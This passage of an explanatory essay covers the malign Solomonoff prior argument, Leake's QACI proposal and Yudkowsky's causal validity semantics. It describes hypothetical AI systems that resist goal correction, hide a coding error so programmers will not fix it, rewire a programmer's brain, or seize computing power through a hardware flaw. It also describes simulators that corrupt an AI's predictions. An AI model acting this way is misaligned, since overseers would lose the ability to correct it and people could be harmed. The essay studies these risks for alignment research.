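3. The civilisation looks for a channel. A hypothesis must output a string of predictions, so the program needs a rule for which part of its universe to read as output. The inhabitants cannot observe this rule, but they can put data in the places where a short rule might look, such as the most energetic events in their universe or the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter.
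4. The civilisation picks a target, meaning someone who uses the prior for an important decision, and writes that person's past observations into the channel. The program's output now fits the target's data, so the program keeps its weight when the target updates.
5. The civilisation continues to predict correctly until a wrong prediction would be useful. It might then predict that every plan except the one it prefers will end in disaster.

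The target makes predictions by consulting every program, including these agents' own, so they do not need to break into its computer.

The argument depends on how complex a benign hypothesis has to be. Since AIXI's hypotheses have to predict the agent's own percepts, a benign hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and "bridge rules" that translate the physics into what the agent's camera will record. Kosoy thinks these rules are extremely complex. The malign hypothesis can use a simpler rule, because the inhabitants of the universe it describes arrange that universe to fit the rule.

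### A comparison of the two hypotheses in bits

All the lengths in this comparison are invented.

| Part of the program | True hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting state | 500 | 500 |
| Address of the target's camera and how to read it | 300 | 0 |
| Channel that the agents control | 0 | 20 |
| Choice of target | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 720 |

The malign hypothesis is 80 bits shorter, so it has 2^80 (about 10^24) times the weight. As long as both hypotheses fit the data, the predictions come almost entirely from the malign one.

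The two physics entries describe different universes of equal complexity, so the difference in weight comes from the other rows. The true hypothesis has to specify one camera among everything in its universe, most of which is rock, gas and empty space, while the agents choose only among people who use the prior for decisions worth influencing. If the choice of target took 280 bits, the two hypotheses would have equal weight. If it took 300, the true one would have 2^20 times as much weight.

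The table also omits several factors that would add to the description length. If such a civilisation has a 1% chance of making the attempt, that adds about 7 bits. If it has to guess the target's model of computation from a million candidates, that adds 20. If the channel opens only very late in the history of the universe, specifying the time might add 30. Together these would cut the advantage from 80 bits to 23, which is still a factor of about eight million, but slightly larger additions would remove it. Nobody knows how to estimate any of these lengths, so the argument shows only that the prior could be malign.

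A true hypothesis might also use a shortcut. It could contain a rule such as "find someone making an important prediction" and then choose among the results, as the agents do. If the rule takes d bits and the choice takes 200, the total is 700 + d, which is shorter than the malign hypothesis if d is less than 20. Wyeth (2025) makes a similar point in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*: if a program could state directly what intelligence is, pointing to the target would be simpler than describing a universe of simulators. The malign hypothesis has an advantage only if specifying intelligence through evolution takes fewer bits than defining it directly.

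### Whether the agents could carry it out

Critics doubt that the agents could know enough about their target. The universal prior is uncomputable, and the agents live in a computable universe, so they cannot run the prior or exactly simulate anyone who does. If the target instead uses a computable approximation that simulates many universes, including the agents' own, then a simulation of the target contains a simulation of the agents, and each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it. The agents would therefore see the target read their message only after the time when they had to write it.

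Defenders reply that the agents can reason about the target without simulating every step, much as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how ministers will choose between them. This is persuasive for finding a channel, since a channel that worked once will probably work again. It is less persuasive for the last step of the argument, choosing a useful lie, because the agents have to know what the target will do with the lie and how the target's world will develop afterwards.

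Another objection is that the agents cannot find the channel. Suppose that the output rule depends on 80 instructions in their universe's program, and that each could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits. The output never affects their universe, so nothing the inhabitants observe can distinguish these possibilities, and they can do no better than guess at random. The usual reply is that they can ignore rules that produce nonsense and write the same data in many places at once, so they do not have to guess a single rule. A camera in the target's world also needs some output rule to read it, and nobody designed that camera to be easy to read. I find no formal treatment that settles how these probabilities compare.

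Wyeth lists further requirements. Life has to evolve fairly early, since specifying a very late time can take many bits. The civilisation has to care a great deal about other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and it needs enormous computing power. The target's universe should be computable and preferably simple, or the agents would have to simulate far more candidates. They may also have to coordinate with other civilisations attempting the same thing. If these civilisations push the target's predictions in different directions, their efforts may partly cancel, or they may agree to divide the influence.

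### Whether more data solves the problem

The error bound for universal induction seems to offer some protection, but it still leaves room for many false predictions. In the example, the true hypothesis has 800 bits, so if it predicts with certainty and is always right, the inductor can give the truth a probability of one half or less at most 800 times. Agents who want lasting influence would have to keep making false predictions, and each one reduces their weight. But the malign hypotheses start with 2^80 times the weight of the true one, so if half of their remaining weight goes into a false prediction at each decision, the true hypothesis catches up only after 80 decisions.

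One false prediction may be enough to cause serious harm if the decision based on it is irreversible. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) notes that a prior can be close to optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for making decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary chooses when they happen. The bound also assumes that a computable process generates the data. The inductor is uncomputable, so the theorem may not cover a world that depends on its predictions, as a powerful AI's world would.

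Wyeth expects the danger to decline over time. The agents' hypothesis must specify when they intervene, and only a few moments have short descriptions. These moments become rarer, so a target who keeps seeing ordinary events should eventually learn that no such intervention is coming. Wyeth adds that the complexity of a moment grows very slowly with time, so the fear could still influence decisions for many years. Wyeth quotes a less optimistic reply by Wei Dai to an earlier post. Wei Dai argues that the simulators can stop each simulation soon after they intervene and use the computing power to start another from the unaltered history, so their total weight would not fall relative to the real world's.

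### Whether bounded approximations inherit the problem

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested replacing the universal prior with a computable one that gives equal weight to all programs of up to N bits that finish within T steps. Its prediction errors exceed those of any program P within these limits by at most about K(P) bits. Another commenter replied that the time limit would usually exclude our own universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. The best remaining hypothesis might then be an efficient reasoning program with goals of its own, which would be malign even though it contains no alien civilisation.

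*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* examines whether simplicity or speed would exclude such programs. A malign program needs goals and plans as well as predictions, but a program that predicts a world full of people already has to represent goals and plans, so a short piece of added code might be enough to make a benign hypothesis malign. A penalty of one bit for each doubling of the running time is as weak here as it was against the physics program. A harsher penalty might exclude simulated universes, but it would not exclude human-like intelligence, since a brain uses roughly the same amount of processing for each output. A program that needed a long calculation before it misbehaved could spread the work over months of ordinary predictions.

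The same essay discusses a "consensus algorithm", which keeps a list of the best hypotheses (for example, the top 100) and makes a prediction only when they all agree. If at least one of them is benign and as accurate as the rest, malign hypotheses can block a prediction but cannot control it. Getting a benign hypothesis onto the list is difficult. With the invented numbers above, malign variants could easily take all 100 places, and a list long enough to be sure of including the true hypothesis might need around 2^80 entries.

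Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* raises a broader concern about systems that people actually train. It argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, so the network generalises in ways people do not endorse, and that this is an alignment problem. The original argument assumes much more, including optimisers inside the prior and a predictor that can reason about civilisations in other universes. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", which I think is reasonable for systems that use the prior only loosely. It is less reassuring for a definition of human values that refers to the exact prior, because a more accurate estimate of that definition will also more closely reflect any malign hypotheses in the prior.

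### Whether this is ordinary reasoning about simulations

Wyeth used to think that the prior's predictions were correct reasoning. If a good method of prediction implies that we may be in a simulation and that the simulators may interfere, then we should believe it too, and this is not an attack. Wei Dai's comparison helps explain this view. Suppose an advanced civilisation runs a trillion copies of our world under the same laws of physics. Describing either the real world or a copy requires the laws, a starting state and a pointer, so each copy should have roughly the same weight as the original. This assumes that pointing to a particular copy takes about as many bits as pointing to the real planet. If picking one copy out of a trillion takes 40 extra bits, all the copies together weigh only about as much as the original.

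Wyeth changed position because the universal prior, like AIXI, does not assume that the reasoner is part of the universe it reasons about. Under this prior, the reasoner's observations could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. A malign hypothesis, in which agents simulate decision-makers, gains weight by explaining why the observations come from a thinking machine. Suppose that 100 of the 300 bits in the true hypothesis's address only specify that the observer is a thinking machine. A method that already assumed this would reduce the true hypothesis to 700 bits and leave the malign one at 720, favouring the true one by a factor of 2^20. Kosoy's physicalist theory tries to build in this kind of assumption, and Kosoy suspects that agents who reason this way would agree with one another about such hypotheses.

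Others think the problem does not depend on these details. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, writes that the part about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" and that a more general argument can replace it. If so, a better prior will not be enough, because a careful reasoner might still conclude that someone is simulating it.

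One proposed response is for the AI to refuse to do what simulators want, because they have no reason to simulate it if they expect it to refuse. A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision rule. Under the malign hypothesis, the agent's world model may begin to predict that almost every available action leads to disaster, without any indication that the prediction is a threat from simulators. A policy of ignoring threats would help only if the agent could recognise the prediction as a threat.

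### When the recorded person is in a simulation

These difficulties are worse for definitions that search for the shortest program behind a record of someone's behaviour. One hazard Christiano listed in 2011 was that simulators could control the recorded person's replies. They would have far greater resources than the person, so they could simulate the whole recording experiment and change the person's surroundings without the person noticing. A program that contains these simulators can reproduce the whole record, since they have no reason to interfere until the record ends.

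In the earlier example, the laws of physics took 3,000 bits and the address of the replies took 2,000. If the laws of the simulators' universe also take 3,000 bits, their channel takes 20 and their choice of target takes 1,500, then the malign program is 4,520 bits long. The universal prior therefore gives it 2^480 times the weight of the 5,000-bit physics program. The search then returns the malign program as H, and the simulators decide how H responds when the definition connects it to an unlimited computer. The simulators also have an unusually strong reason to target this person, because H's answers set the goals of a powerful AI.

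An inductor that predicts a camera image will eventually see the real image, and a hypothesis that predicted something else will lose weight. But no real person will ever sit at the unlimited computer, so no observation can show that H gave the wrong answer. Collecting a longer record beforehand would not help either, as long as the simulators can keep matching it.

A designer could try to exclude programs in which anyone controls the person's replies. The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a proposal that locates a file instead of a person, adds filters for a similar purpose. But people also influence one another's replies in the real world. For example, the researchers who ask the questions control part of what the person sees, so a filter would have to distinguish them from simulators who do the same from outside the simulation.

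## Locating a file and asking what would have followed had it been different

A file is a string of bits, so a mathematical definition can specify it exactly, but nobody can specify a person this way. The proposal called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) is therefore to identify one file on one person's computer and ask what the person would have written in reply if the file had contained a message. Tamsin Leake, founder of the non-profit Orthogonal, developed the proposal in 2022 and 2023. Leake and Persson give the mathematics in a post on formalising the plan, and Leake explains it more gradually in a dialogue between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*.

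Leake took part of the idea from Kosoy's protocol, which searches each world hypothesis for the agent that caused the AI to exist. Leake wanted more assurance that the search would find the intended user and not a nearby fly or the process of evolution. A random file can be identified with more confidence than an agent can, because a particular string of n random bits has only a 2^(−n) chance of appearing in any given place by accident.

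### One interval

A computer generates a random file of perhaps several gigabytes, called the question, and a person reads it immediately. In the real world the file is noise and needs no reply. But the person has decided beforehand that if it contains a readable message, they will work on it for about a week and then store a second file, called the answer. The designers launch the AI later.

The definition covers all world hypotheses, weighted by simplicity. It locates the question in each one and specifies the answer that would have followed if a message of the same length had been in the question's place. The AI only has to estimate that answer, and nobody actually sends the message.

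*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version, starts with a real question and a real answer and searches for both files. In the later version the answer exists only in the counterfactual, so the definition needs a way to identify it. Otherwise the search would return whatever string was easiest to find. Leake and Persson have the person's computer attach a signature, a long string that a slow function calculates from the answer. The designers must be able to run this function, but it must take too much computation for the AI and be too slow for the programs that locate files. If one of those programs could run it, it could output a made-up answer with a valid signature. Leake and Persson suggest a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary ones, but they assume such a function exists and do not supply one.

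The interval ends before the AI's launch, so the AI cannot manipulate the person's reply. The AI does not choose the question either, and the expression takes no input, so nothing the AI does can change the expression's value.

### Long chains of questions

The first message is a fixed request for a good way to score actions, padded with zeros to the length of the original file. The answer must be an expression in a formal mathematical language, and its value must be a function that gives every available action a number. Scoring actions instead of outcomes is enough because the AI returns only one action, such as a command for a computer to execute, and then halts. Leake expects that this action would almost certainly be to build and launch a better AI.

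Nobody could work out a good scoring function in a week, so the person may answer with an expression that refers to QACI itself. They could, for example, write ten pages of notes and return an expression that means "the answer that would have followed if the question had been these notes". Evaluating it leads to a second interval, in which the same person starts from the same moment and reads the notes. A thousand intervals in a row would give about 19 years of work, although the person in each one knows of the earlier work only through the notes. This resembles Christiano's human who consults copies of themselves.

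The expression can also include calculations that no physical computer could finish, and the next interval receives the result. So the person effectively has an unlimited computer, as in Christiano's earlier proposal.

A single failed interval can break a long chain, for example if the person in it is hit by a truck. If each interval had a 1% chance of failing, a chain of 500 would succeed less than 1% of the time. Leake proposes arranging the intervals in a large branching graph instead, so that later ones can compare several earlier answers and ignore any that make no sense. If five intervals attempted each step and one success was enough, all five would fail only once in ten billion attempts. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so it does not apply to a blind spot or moral error that the person brings to every interval.

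Errors in locating the file could accumulate in the same way, so the definition locates the question once and passes that location to the later calls.

### How the definition weighs a location

Leake and Persson use pairs of programs to define what it means for a file to be "in" a world. The first program in each pair splits a complete state of the world into the file and the rest. The second combines the same rest with any file of the same length and returns a complete state. This is the original state if the file is unchanged and a counterfactual state if it is different. The first program must be able to find the new file in the counterfactual state. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the first program might read one row of cells and the second might rewrite that row.

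Many pairs of programs will pass this test, and the definition gives each a weight. In words,

weight of a location = simplicity × position in time × shared past ÷ running time

averaged over all the files that could replace the original.

Much as in the universal prior, simpler locations get more weight. Locations that resemble one another also get more weight, because the definition counts the information they share only once. An example is the method for reading a laptop's memory from the state of its particles. Suppose this method takes 400 bits and each file's address takes another 30. Four files would need 1,720 bits if each had its own copy of the method, but they need only 520 bits together. A false answer that needed a separate 200-bit method would have 2^200 times less weight than a real one.

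The second factor favours states that are close in time. For each pair of programs, the definition keeps only the states that the hypothesis weights most heavily as futures of the starting point. These should be the earliest states in which the pair works. If the same two programs would also find a forged answer a century later, the forgery does not count.

The shared past measures how much history the counterfactual state has in common with the real one. It penalises a second program that changes the file by also changing much of the rest of the world. Dividing by the running time adds a weak penalty of about one bit for each doubling. This penalty applies only to the two programs that find and replace the file, so the time taken to run the world's physics doesn't count.

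Leake and Persson then build the score of an action from these locations:

1. Take a possible starting state of the universe and a piece of shared information about how to read files, each with its weight.
2. Locate the question and two further files, called observations. One dates from before the question and the other from between the question and the AI's launch. They might include the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia, a language model and an explanation of the plan.
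3. Discard the combination unless the second observation lies in the future of the question.
4. Replace the question with the opening request, find the signed answers that follow, and rescale their weights to sum to one.
5. Evaluate each answer as mathematics, which gives a function that scores actions.
6. Combine these functions over all starting states and locations, for instance by a weighted average.

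The rescaling in step 4 keeps a hypothesis from losing weight just because its answer is hard to find. Leake wants this because a long chain of intervals may do complicated things before it produces an answer. But if the person fails to reply in some hypothesis, and the only signed string there is an impostor, the rescaling gives the impostor all of that hypothesis's influence.

For the physics, Leake and Persson suggest a universal quantum computer that runs from every possible starting tape. Each step is weighted by the inverse square of its number, so step 1,000 has a millionth of the weight of step 1. If the weight halved at every step instead, step 1,000 would have 2^(−999) times the weight of step 1, and any world that took long to compute would have almost no weight. A commenter on Leake's dialogue objected that the choice looks arbitrary. Leake largely concedes this in the dialogue,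 since other powers would also give a finite total and he picks the square because it is simple.

### A three-bit example

Consider a world with nine cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. Three coin flips fill cells 1 to 3, which hold the question. A machine then copies their contents to cells 4 to 6 as a backup. Finally, a person reads cells 1 to 3 as a binary number, adds one, and writes the result in cells 7 to 9. In the real history, the coins give 101 (five), so the person writes 110 (six).

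What would the person have written if the question had been 010 (two)? The correct answer is 011 (three). Both locations below find 101 in the real world, and their lengths are invented.

| Location | Length in bits | Effect of inserting 010 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 to 3 | 6 | The person reads 010 | 011 |
| Cells 4 to 6 | 7 | The person still reads 101 | 110 |

By simplicity alone, the correct location has twice the weight of the backup, so 011 gets two thirds of the weight and 110 gets one third. If the backup were one bit simpler to describe than the correct location, the wrong answer would get two thirds. Requiring the question to come before the answer does not help, because the backup also comes before the answer.

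The shared past does help. The coins could have landed on 010, so there is a history that matches the real one up to the flips and has 010 in cells 1 to 3. If the copying machine never fails, no history has 101 in cells 1 to 3 and 010 in the backup, so the backup, which is the wrong location, has no shared past and loses all its weight. If the machine sometimes makes mistakes, such histories exist and the backup keeps some weight.

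Three bits are far too few in practice. A world with 800 other groups of three random cells would contain about 100 accidental copies of 101.

### Naive and adversarial mislocation

Leake distinguishes two ways in which the search could locate the wrong object. In a naive mislocation, the programs accidentally pick out an irrelevant object, such as a copy of the file produced by random motion, and inserting a message there yields garbage. Leake hopes that this garbage has no consistent bias, so that the correct locations outweigh it in the average.

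That hope is fairly plausible for the later version, because garbage will almost never carry a valid signature and evaluate to a scoring function. It was less plausible for the earlier one. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* warns that useless results might drown out the useful ones, or that details of how the universal computer encodes programs might dominate the scores. It suggests showing the person every pair of actions in both orders and counting a preference only when the two replies agree. This would remove a bias towards whichever action came first, but not a bias towards a particular action.

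In an adversarial mislocation, an agent arranges for the search to find something it controls. The agent might be an alien superintelligence or an AI on Earth, possibly one that QACI itself led to. It could fill its surroundings with files that look like the question or the answer and are very easy to find. The rough sketch notes this danger in its own design, which accepts people answering questions anywhere in the world, including in the future, and proposes favouring people who come causally before the AI. The later version adds the two observations, the preference for early states, and the shared information about how to read files.

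These measures work best against an AI that appears after the interval and leaves forgeries behind. They are weaker against simulators who copy our history, because a faithful copy has the same files in the same order on the same kind of laptop. Such a copy may appear much later in the computation of the simulators' universe, but the quadratic weighting penalizes this only mildly. A file that appears a trillion times later loses a factor of 10^24, or about 80 bits, and other parts of the hypothesis could offset this, as in the argument that the universal prior is malign. The preference for early states also applies separately to each pair of programs, so an agent can avoid this preference by making a different pair work.

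Leake also considers an agent that generates random files and happens to produce the real question. Quantum physics makes this harder to dismiss, because in the many-worlds interpretation every outcome of a random process occurs in some branch, so the agent will succeed in a few of them. In the three-bit world, suppose cells 4 to 6 belong to a rival machine that flips its own coins and also gets 101. The rival reads its cells and writes 111 as the answer. Changing those cells to 010 is now compatible with a shared past, so the factor that excluded the backup does not exclude the rival. A particular file of several gigabytes would be produced this way in only an extraordinarily small share of branches, but Leake does not claim to know that the share is small enough, and asks someone with a better grasp of physics to check.

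Leake also hopes that people inside the intervals will find a decision theory that makes threats from such agents harmless. The definition could also combine the scoring functions using a bargaining method called Rose instead of averaging them. Rose is designed to make threats unprofitable, so it could limit how much an adversary gains by threatening the other parties. It does not stop the adversary from becoming one of the bargaining parties.

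### Criticism, replies and later history

People usually first object to QACI that nobody could compute it. *The formal goal is a pointer* replies that the formula only has to refer to human values, because a very capable AI will learn them anyway. The cryptographic-hash objection to Christiano's proposal still applies, since the AI may not notice that the formula refers to a person. The observations include an explanation of the plan, which should make this easier to discover, and Leake adds that the AI could ask people for help.

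Orthogonal defended the general approach in a May 2023 strategy statement, arguing that a goal made of human concepts breaks when the AI's concepts change, as with Soares's diamond-making system, but that a goal made entirely of mathematics does not. One commenter replied that even the foundations of mathematics could shift, and that alignment should be a continuing process. Another doubted that moral judgement, which depends on fuzzy recognition, could ever fit into a formula. QACI mostly avoids the second problem because the person may return an expression that scores each action by the rating it gets in a further interval, which leaves the fuzzy judgement with the person.

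Other critics wanted a plan that could begin with weaker systems. A commenter on Leake's dialogue thought the scheme would work only if the AI were strongly superintelligent, and preferred a design with a "capabilities dial" that people could turn up just far enough. Orthogonal's side answered a similar comment by pointing out that the scheme had changed to rate actions instead of worlds. With that change, a weaker AI might return human-readable advice or a textbook instead of a plan to take control of the world. This helps only if a weak AI can estimate the scores reasonably well, which nobody has shown.

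The same commenter wanted to see the method tried on easier problems, such as making diamond. The reply was that diamond is harder, because a designer would have to define it in terms of physics, whereas QACI only has to find data causally connected to a human. If the people in the intervals wanted diamonds, they could work out the definition themselves.

Leake's design also depends on confining the AI. In the dialogue, the AI's only goal is to return an action with a high score, and nothing makes it avoid harm along the way. If it could affect the world through a hardware flaw, it would have a reason to seize computing power and kill everyone in the process. Leake therefore wants the single action it returns to be its only useful way to influence the world. Leake lists better confinement among the open problems but asks readers not to publish some of the work on it, because this might help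 others build dangerous systems.

In *Orthogonal*, the April 2023 announcement, Leake called QACI the organisation's main agenda and expected significant progress within months to years. The strategy statement was bleaker about the final outcome and expressed doubt that the plan would save even one world in ten. What happened after 2023 is unclear. In February 2026, Leake's profile on the forum LessWrong still led with the founding announcement, and in March 2026 a donation page for Orthogonal still carried Leake's original text. Old text left online is weak evidence that anyone is still working on the plan. A lack of new publications would not be conclusive either, because Leake had promised considerable caution about what Orthogonal would publish.

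### What the definition assumes

The definition assumes that the file identifies one place in the world. Randomness makes accidental matches rare, but computers copy files constantly. Within minutes, a file of several gigabytes may pass through a drive, working memory and a backup. If one copy is changed, the person may still be reading another.

The counterfactual also has to be well defined. If quantum events generate the question, then in some branches they produced a readable message instead, and the world up to that moment is the same. If an ordinary program generates it from a short seed, there may be no seed that produces the message. The counterfactual state would then have no natural history, and its shared past might be zero. Averaging also causes a problem, because almost all possible files are noise, so the shared-past factor tests a location almost entirely on files that the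 person would ignore. A second program that handled noise correctly but mishandled readable messages would lose almost nothing on this factor, and only the extra bits needed to describe it would count against it.

Finally, the person has to answer well in a strange situation. Someone who opens a random file and finds a clear request in it can infer that they are almost certainly in a counterfactual that an AI is considering. Leake thinks a person who understands this can stay calm and cooperate, since their answer affects a world more real than their own. Leake claims to be able to do this. Leake also expects a reasonable person to ask for a process in which everyone can reflect on their values, rather than whatever they happen to want that week. Nobody has tested either expectation, and the second makes the choice of person very important.

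The world around the person also has to remain safe for the whole week. Leake lists the launch of a hostile AI during an interval as an unsolved problem. The preference for early answers does not help if that AI stores a signed answer before the person does. If the chance of a launch were one in 10,000 per interval, a chain of a thousand intervals would have about a 10% chance of at least one, and the people in later intervals would be reading notes that the hostile AI had written.

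## What an AI can learn about its makers from its own design

QACI depends on a special file that someone prepares in advance, but every AI already contains code that its makers produced. An AI that understood how people write software could treat this code as evidence of what its makers were trying to do, and correct the places where they failed. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI, called this "causal validity semantics". It appears to be the oldest version of the idea that an AI should find its goals by studying its origins.

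### Goals as hypotheses

The design begins with a reason an AI might resist correction. Suppose an AI has three goals and a programmer wants to delete the third. If the AI judges the change by its current goals, it expects to achieve all three without the change and only two with it, so it tries to prevent the change.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the AI treat its written goals as hypotheses about something outside itself that the programmers know imperfectly. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of its goal, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has about an 81% chance of achieving the real goal. The programmers' corrections can improve the description, so the AI has a reason to keep listening to them.

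Causal validity semantics applies the same attitude to the AI's whole design. The AI traces how its code came to exist, from the programmers' intentions through their plans to their keystrokes. Yudkowsky compares errors in this process to typing "frqendly" instead of "friendly". The writer deletes the q unless there is some particular reason to prefer the new word. The AI should likewise treat bugs, bits flipped by radiation, and designs that do not work as the programmers pictured them as errors, and restore what would have been there without them. If the programmers came to see causal validity semantics as a mistake, the AI could even discard it.

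An AI can also correct errors in its programmers' reasoning. Suppose a hospital's programmers want patients to recover quickly, wrongly believe that long bed rest speeds recovery, and tell the AI to maximise bed rest. They typed what they meant to, but an AI that models their reasoning could keep the aim, drop the false belief and work out a better goal. This is riskier than fixing a typing mistake, because the AI might misunderstand a value and treat it as a false belief.

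### A missing minus sign

The inference follows Bayes's rule, with the possible intentions as the hypotheses and the code as the data.

Imagine an AI that schedules hospital appointments. Its code adds a point for every minute that patients wait, so the AI scores better when they wait longer. Either the programmers wanted this, or they wanted shorter waits and left out a minus sign. All the probabilities below are invented.

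| Intention | Probability before seeing the code | Chance of this code | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter waits | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.0009999 | 91% |
| Longer waits | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.0000999 | 9% |

The code is 999 times as likely under the second intention, but so few people want patients to wait longer that a typing mistake is still the better explanation. This conclusion depends mostly on what the AI knows about people. If it started with equal probabilities for the two intentions, it would put the chance of a mistake at only 0.1% and follow the code as written.

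If the AI is 91% confident that the programmers intended shorter waits, it also has a good reason to ask them. Suppose that doing what they intended is worth 1 and doing the opposite is worth −1. Shortening the waits immediately has an expected value of about 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. If the programmers would answer truthfully, asking first is worth 1 minus the downside of asking, so the AI should ask unless that downside is greater than 0.18.

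*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* works through a similar calculation for the programmers' replies. In its example, an AI is 90% sure that an action is good. The programmers condemn 90% of bad actions but only one in 10,000 good ones, so if they condemn this one, the chance that it is good falls to 0.1%. But the AI's trust in their replies comes largely from the programmers themselves. Liars also claim to be honest, so the programmers' claim to be honest barely changes the odds that they are. If the AI has independent reason to think there is a 0.2% chance that the programmers overstate everything, their assurances cannot raise its confidence above 99.8%. A deliberate lie about something basic would damage the AI's trust much more than an honest mistake, because the AI would expect further lies to protect the first.

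Later work applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning rewards. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in the context where it was written. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on roads and grass, and the reward gives water a value of zero because the test routes have none. A heavy penalty for water would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the zero is no evidence that water is safe. If the robot assigns a 30% chance that crossing water loses 100 points, and the shortcut gains 5, crossing has an expected value of −25 and the robot should go round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report experiments in which approximate versions of this inference helped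 to reduce harmful side effects. The method still assumes a starting distribution over what the designer might want, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states this assumption explicitly.

### Why knowing one's origins does not supply a motive

An AI could make all these inferences correctly and ignore the result. If the scheduling AI only wants the points in its code, learning that the programmers probably left out a minus sign gives it a reason to hide the mistake so they won't fix it, but no reason to shorten the waits.

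Soares makes the same point about humans and evolution, using the example of contraception. Natural selection gave people desires for food, sex and company, but knowing why they have these desires does not make them want to serve natural selection.

Unlike evolution, an AI's programmers have intentions that it could obey, but knowing those intentions does not give the AI a reason to follow them. Someone may know that their parents raised them to be a doctor and still become a musician. Yudkowsky writes in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that the causal link between humans and an AI does not prove that the AI should follow a human purpose. He claims only that an AI looking for a different source of purpose would have to explain where that source came from. This argument has force for an AI that already distrusts goals of accidental origin, but not for a system that simply pursues points, because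 it does not need an explanation.

The best reply is that designers can write the deference into the goal:

U(outcome) = the sum, over possible intentions i, of P(i | code and history) × uᵢ(outcome)

Here uᵢ is the utility function the makers had in mind if their intention was i. The AI now cares about the posterior over intentions because its goal is defined in terms of that posterior. Evolution could not have given humans a goal like this, since our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness that selection could attach a desire to. The human case therefore shows that knowing what one was designed for does not by itself lead to deference, but not that designers are unable to build deference in.

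The reply means the designers have less to get right, but they still have to get the deference rule right. If the goals take 10,000 lines of code and the rule takes 50, a single randomly placed typing mistake has only about a 0.5% chance of landing in the rule. The AI can use the rule to repair the other 10,000 lines, but if the rule itself is broken badly enough, the AI has no reason to repair anything. A conceptual mistake in the rule is also more likely than a typing mistake. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined dialogues, an AI decides that its real goal is to make its programmer satisfied with its goals, and proposes to rewire the programmer's brain. In another, an AI with causal validity semantics readily accepts its programmer's correction, but it has already turned the American Midwest into copies of him.

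The second dialogue shows that an AI also needs to be cautious before the correction arrives. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, a message to a mailing list, gives a reason for caution that the AI could accept. People can probably recover later if the AI goes along with programmers who are wrong, but they may not be able to if it defies programmers who are right. He is also "tentatively" ready to call the design "structurally inescapable", because any failure he can imagine should look wrong to an AI that models him as a fallible programmer. That argument covers only failures that leave both the AI's deference and its model of the programmer intact.

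### Which optimiser counts

To work out "what my makers intended", an AI must also decide who its makers are. In 2001 it was natural to think of a small team writing code. A modern neural network has no line of code that states its goal. Gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, shapes its behaviour, and many people and processes influence this training. The table gives a simplified account of what each influence would favour when a user asks such a network whether to stop taking a medicine.

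| Influence on the network | What it pushed towards | Answer it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Low error in training | Whatever would have scored best in training |
| The developers | An assistant they would be happy to release | Accurate advice with suitable warnings |
| Their employer | A successful product | Advice that keeps the customer and avoids a lawsuit |
| The people whose text it learned from | Many aims, mostly unrelated to AI | Anything from a doctor's advice to an advertisement for herbs |
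| Evolution | More copies of genes | Whatever leads to more descendants |

The choice of maker also determines what counts as an error. If human raters reward flattery and the network learns to flatter, gradient descent has worked properly, but the developers have a fault to correct. Their employer might be content with the flattery if it sells. The AI therefore has to know whose purpose a part of its design fails before it can discard that part as an error.

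One possible rule is to trace the AI's origins back to the nearest agent, meaning an optimiser that chooses actions based on its observations. This rule skips gradient descent and reaches the developers, who can make the network's task easier by recording their intentions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training. But it also lists several Claude models among its contributors. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, the nearest agent may be another AI, and the rule would stop before reaching a human.

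Another rule is to count anyone whose actions the AI's existence depended on. Kosoy's protocol starts from a formal version of this rule, which picks out agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. By itself, the rule includes a great many people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* notes that an AI's causal history includes the project's funders and everyone who could have interfered and chose not to. The book also distinguishes what the AI's existence depends on from what its content depends on. An asteroid could have prevented the project, but its absence did not determine the AI's goals. A rule based on content would count people whose different choices would have led to different goals. This favours the developers over the chip factory, but it is unclear whether the writers of the training text would count, since removing any one of them would change almost nothing even though removing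 them all would change nearly everything.

Yudkowsky wanted the result not to depend on which programmers built the AI. His rule traces back through the individual programmers to the traits nearly all humans share and the normal range of human abilities, leaving out personal beliefs and personality. He expects selfish wishes to largely cancel when the AI combines everyone's preferences, because each favours a different person, while shared wishes for fairness add up. If a hundred people each want a whole cake, each wish has one supporter, but an equal division could have nearly a hundred. The weakness is that shared prejudices add up too. If most people care little about animals, combining their preferences will not correct this. Yudkowsky also relies on the AI to idealise human reasoning, which requires a standard for what counts as an improvement.

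In the 2002 message, an imaginary programmer tells an AI that its "roots" should extend past its programmers to all six billion people then alive and, more tentatively, to future sentient beings. Both stopping points are moral judgements about whose interests matter, and the causal history does not determine either. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised the theory's definition of the AI's objective to roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

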